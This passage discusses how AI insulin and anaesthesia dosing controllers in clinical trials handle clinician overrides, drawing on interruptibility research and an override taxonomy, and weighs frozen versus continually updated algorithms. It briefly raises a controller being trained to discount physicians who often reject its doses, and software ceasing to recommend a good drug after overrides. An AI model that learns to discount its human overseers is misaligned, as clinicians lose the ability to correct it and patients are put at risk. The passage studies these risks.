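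The framework treats an interruption as a change to the system's own actions, such as a reduced pump rate, so it also leaves out interventions that change the patient directly. For example, if the controller gives too much insulin and the participant's husband brings her juice, the record will contain a large dose followed by normal glucose. Unless someone enters the juice, even a controller using Q-learning may learn that the dose was right.

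Planned interruptions raise another problem. If a controller has advance notice that the pump will be off from two o'clock, it should prepare for that, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may require a completely different solution.

### Learning from the override itself

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen the correct reward, so the system has nothing to learn from being interrupted. In a clinical trial, the reward may be wrong. The Stanford propofol controller's reward depended only on the brain-activity index. If an anaesthetist had stopped the controller because a volunteer wasn't breathing, the override would have shown that the reward left out breathing.

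By contrast, *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats an override as evidence of which action the clinician considers better. It divides overrides into five types, each needing a different correction. The examples below are invented to fit a dosing trial.

| Type | Example | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The nurse knows that the patient's feed is about to stop | The information the controller receives |
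| Judgement | The physician has the same data but wants a lower blood pressure | The reward |
| Workflow | Nobody is free to watch the pump, so staff choose a fixed rate | Nothing, and the override stays out of the training data |
| Protocol | A hospital rule limits the dose on ordinary wards | The rules the software takes into account |
| Capability | A junior doctor has never given such a high dose and reduces it | Support for the doctor |

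Distinguishing capability overrides from other types matters because a system that learned equally from every override could stop giving good advice. In Singh et al.'s example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a recommended heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to start it. The software then treats the drug as a poor choice and stops recommending it. Singh et al. call this error *suppression bias*.

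Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. The model estimates the probability that a clinician prefers her own action to the recommended one as

probability = σ(*b* × (value of her action − value of the recommendation))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *b* rises with her skill. If her action really is better by 1 point, an expert with a *b* of 2.5 would prefer it about 92% of the time and a beginner with a *b* of 0.5 only about 62%. The beginner's choice therefore reveals less about which action is better.

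This method is more realistic than ignoring overrides, but it makes it easy for the developer to dismiss criticism. A company could label physicians who often reject its doses as less capable and train the controller to discount them. The type of override also usually has to be guessed because clinicians don't label their decisions, although a log with reasons would help. Singh and colleagues work at a company, Altitude, and have not yet reported tests of their predictions. They designed the method for recommendations in chronic care, where a clinician has time to think, whereas someone stopping a propofol pump may have only seconds.

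The two approaches are useful for different overrides. A controller should ignore a pause for a scan when learning. If someone stops the device because the patient isn't breathing, the developers should reconsider the reward. Software can't reliably distinguish these cases using the dose record, so during a trial, people should review the overrides before any of them changes the dosing rule.

### Freezing or updating the algorithm

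The simplest protection is to fix the dosing rule before the first patient enrolls and keep it unchanged until the trial ends. A controller with a fixed rule can still adapt to each patient, for instance by re-estimating their insulin sensitivity every day.

*Putting the I in AML*, a review of AI in acute myeloid leukaemia, recommends starting with a small safety study of model-guided dosing. The study would have stopping rules set in advance, and the algorithm would not learn from patients in real time.

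Frequent updates make results hard to interpret. In the trial protocol *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, reviewers check a chatbot's answers to heart patients every day, and the team uses the errors to update the system weekly. This may suit health education, where reviewers can correct a poor answer the next day. A six-month dosing trial with weekly updates would test about 26 versions. If it enrolled 1,000 patients, each version would treat about 38. Even if none of those 38 suffered a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 8%. If one frozen version treated all 1,000 and none suffered the harm, the rate could be no higher than about 0.3%.

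Freezing the algorithm has drawbacks, though. Over a three-year trial, the hospital's sensors or patient population may change, and the company may end up selling a newer version than the one it tested. Rokach observes that AI trials often evaluate "moving targets". Van Amsterdam, Oberst and colleagues took up the subject in *Clinical trials for continuously monitored and updated AI systems* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2026). Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, propose trials in which a system keeps learning from new data and from its users under continuous monitoring. Their framework is tailored to large language models, and monitoring may detect a bad update to an insulin-dosing algorithm only after it has harmed someone.

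*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a more controlled option, the adaptive platform trial, in which new versions are added as treatment groups and old ones are removed under rules written in advance. For a dosing controller, each version could stay unchanged while it treats patients. A new version would first run alongside the old one without controlling doses, and then only newly enrolled patients would be randomly assigned to it.

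Silent running can't replace that last stage. Once the two versions calculate different doses, the patient's later readings reflect only the dose given, so they can't show how the new version would have adjusted to the effects of its own dose.

The report has to identify the software, whichever design a sponsor chooses. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, published in 2020, says trial protocols should state the algorithm's version and how staff will act on its recommendations. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*, those standards did not yet cover algorithms that keep learning.

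Urgent repairs are an exception to any freeze. If a controller treats old sensor readings as new, the sponsor should correct it, record the date and report results from before and after the correction separately. Supervisors have learned when to distrust the old version, so after any change, even a good one, they may look for the wrong mistakes. They need retraining before the new version treats patients, and the trial should count overrides separately for each version.
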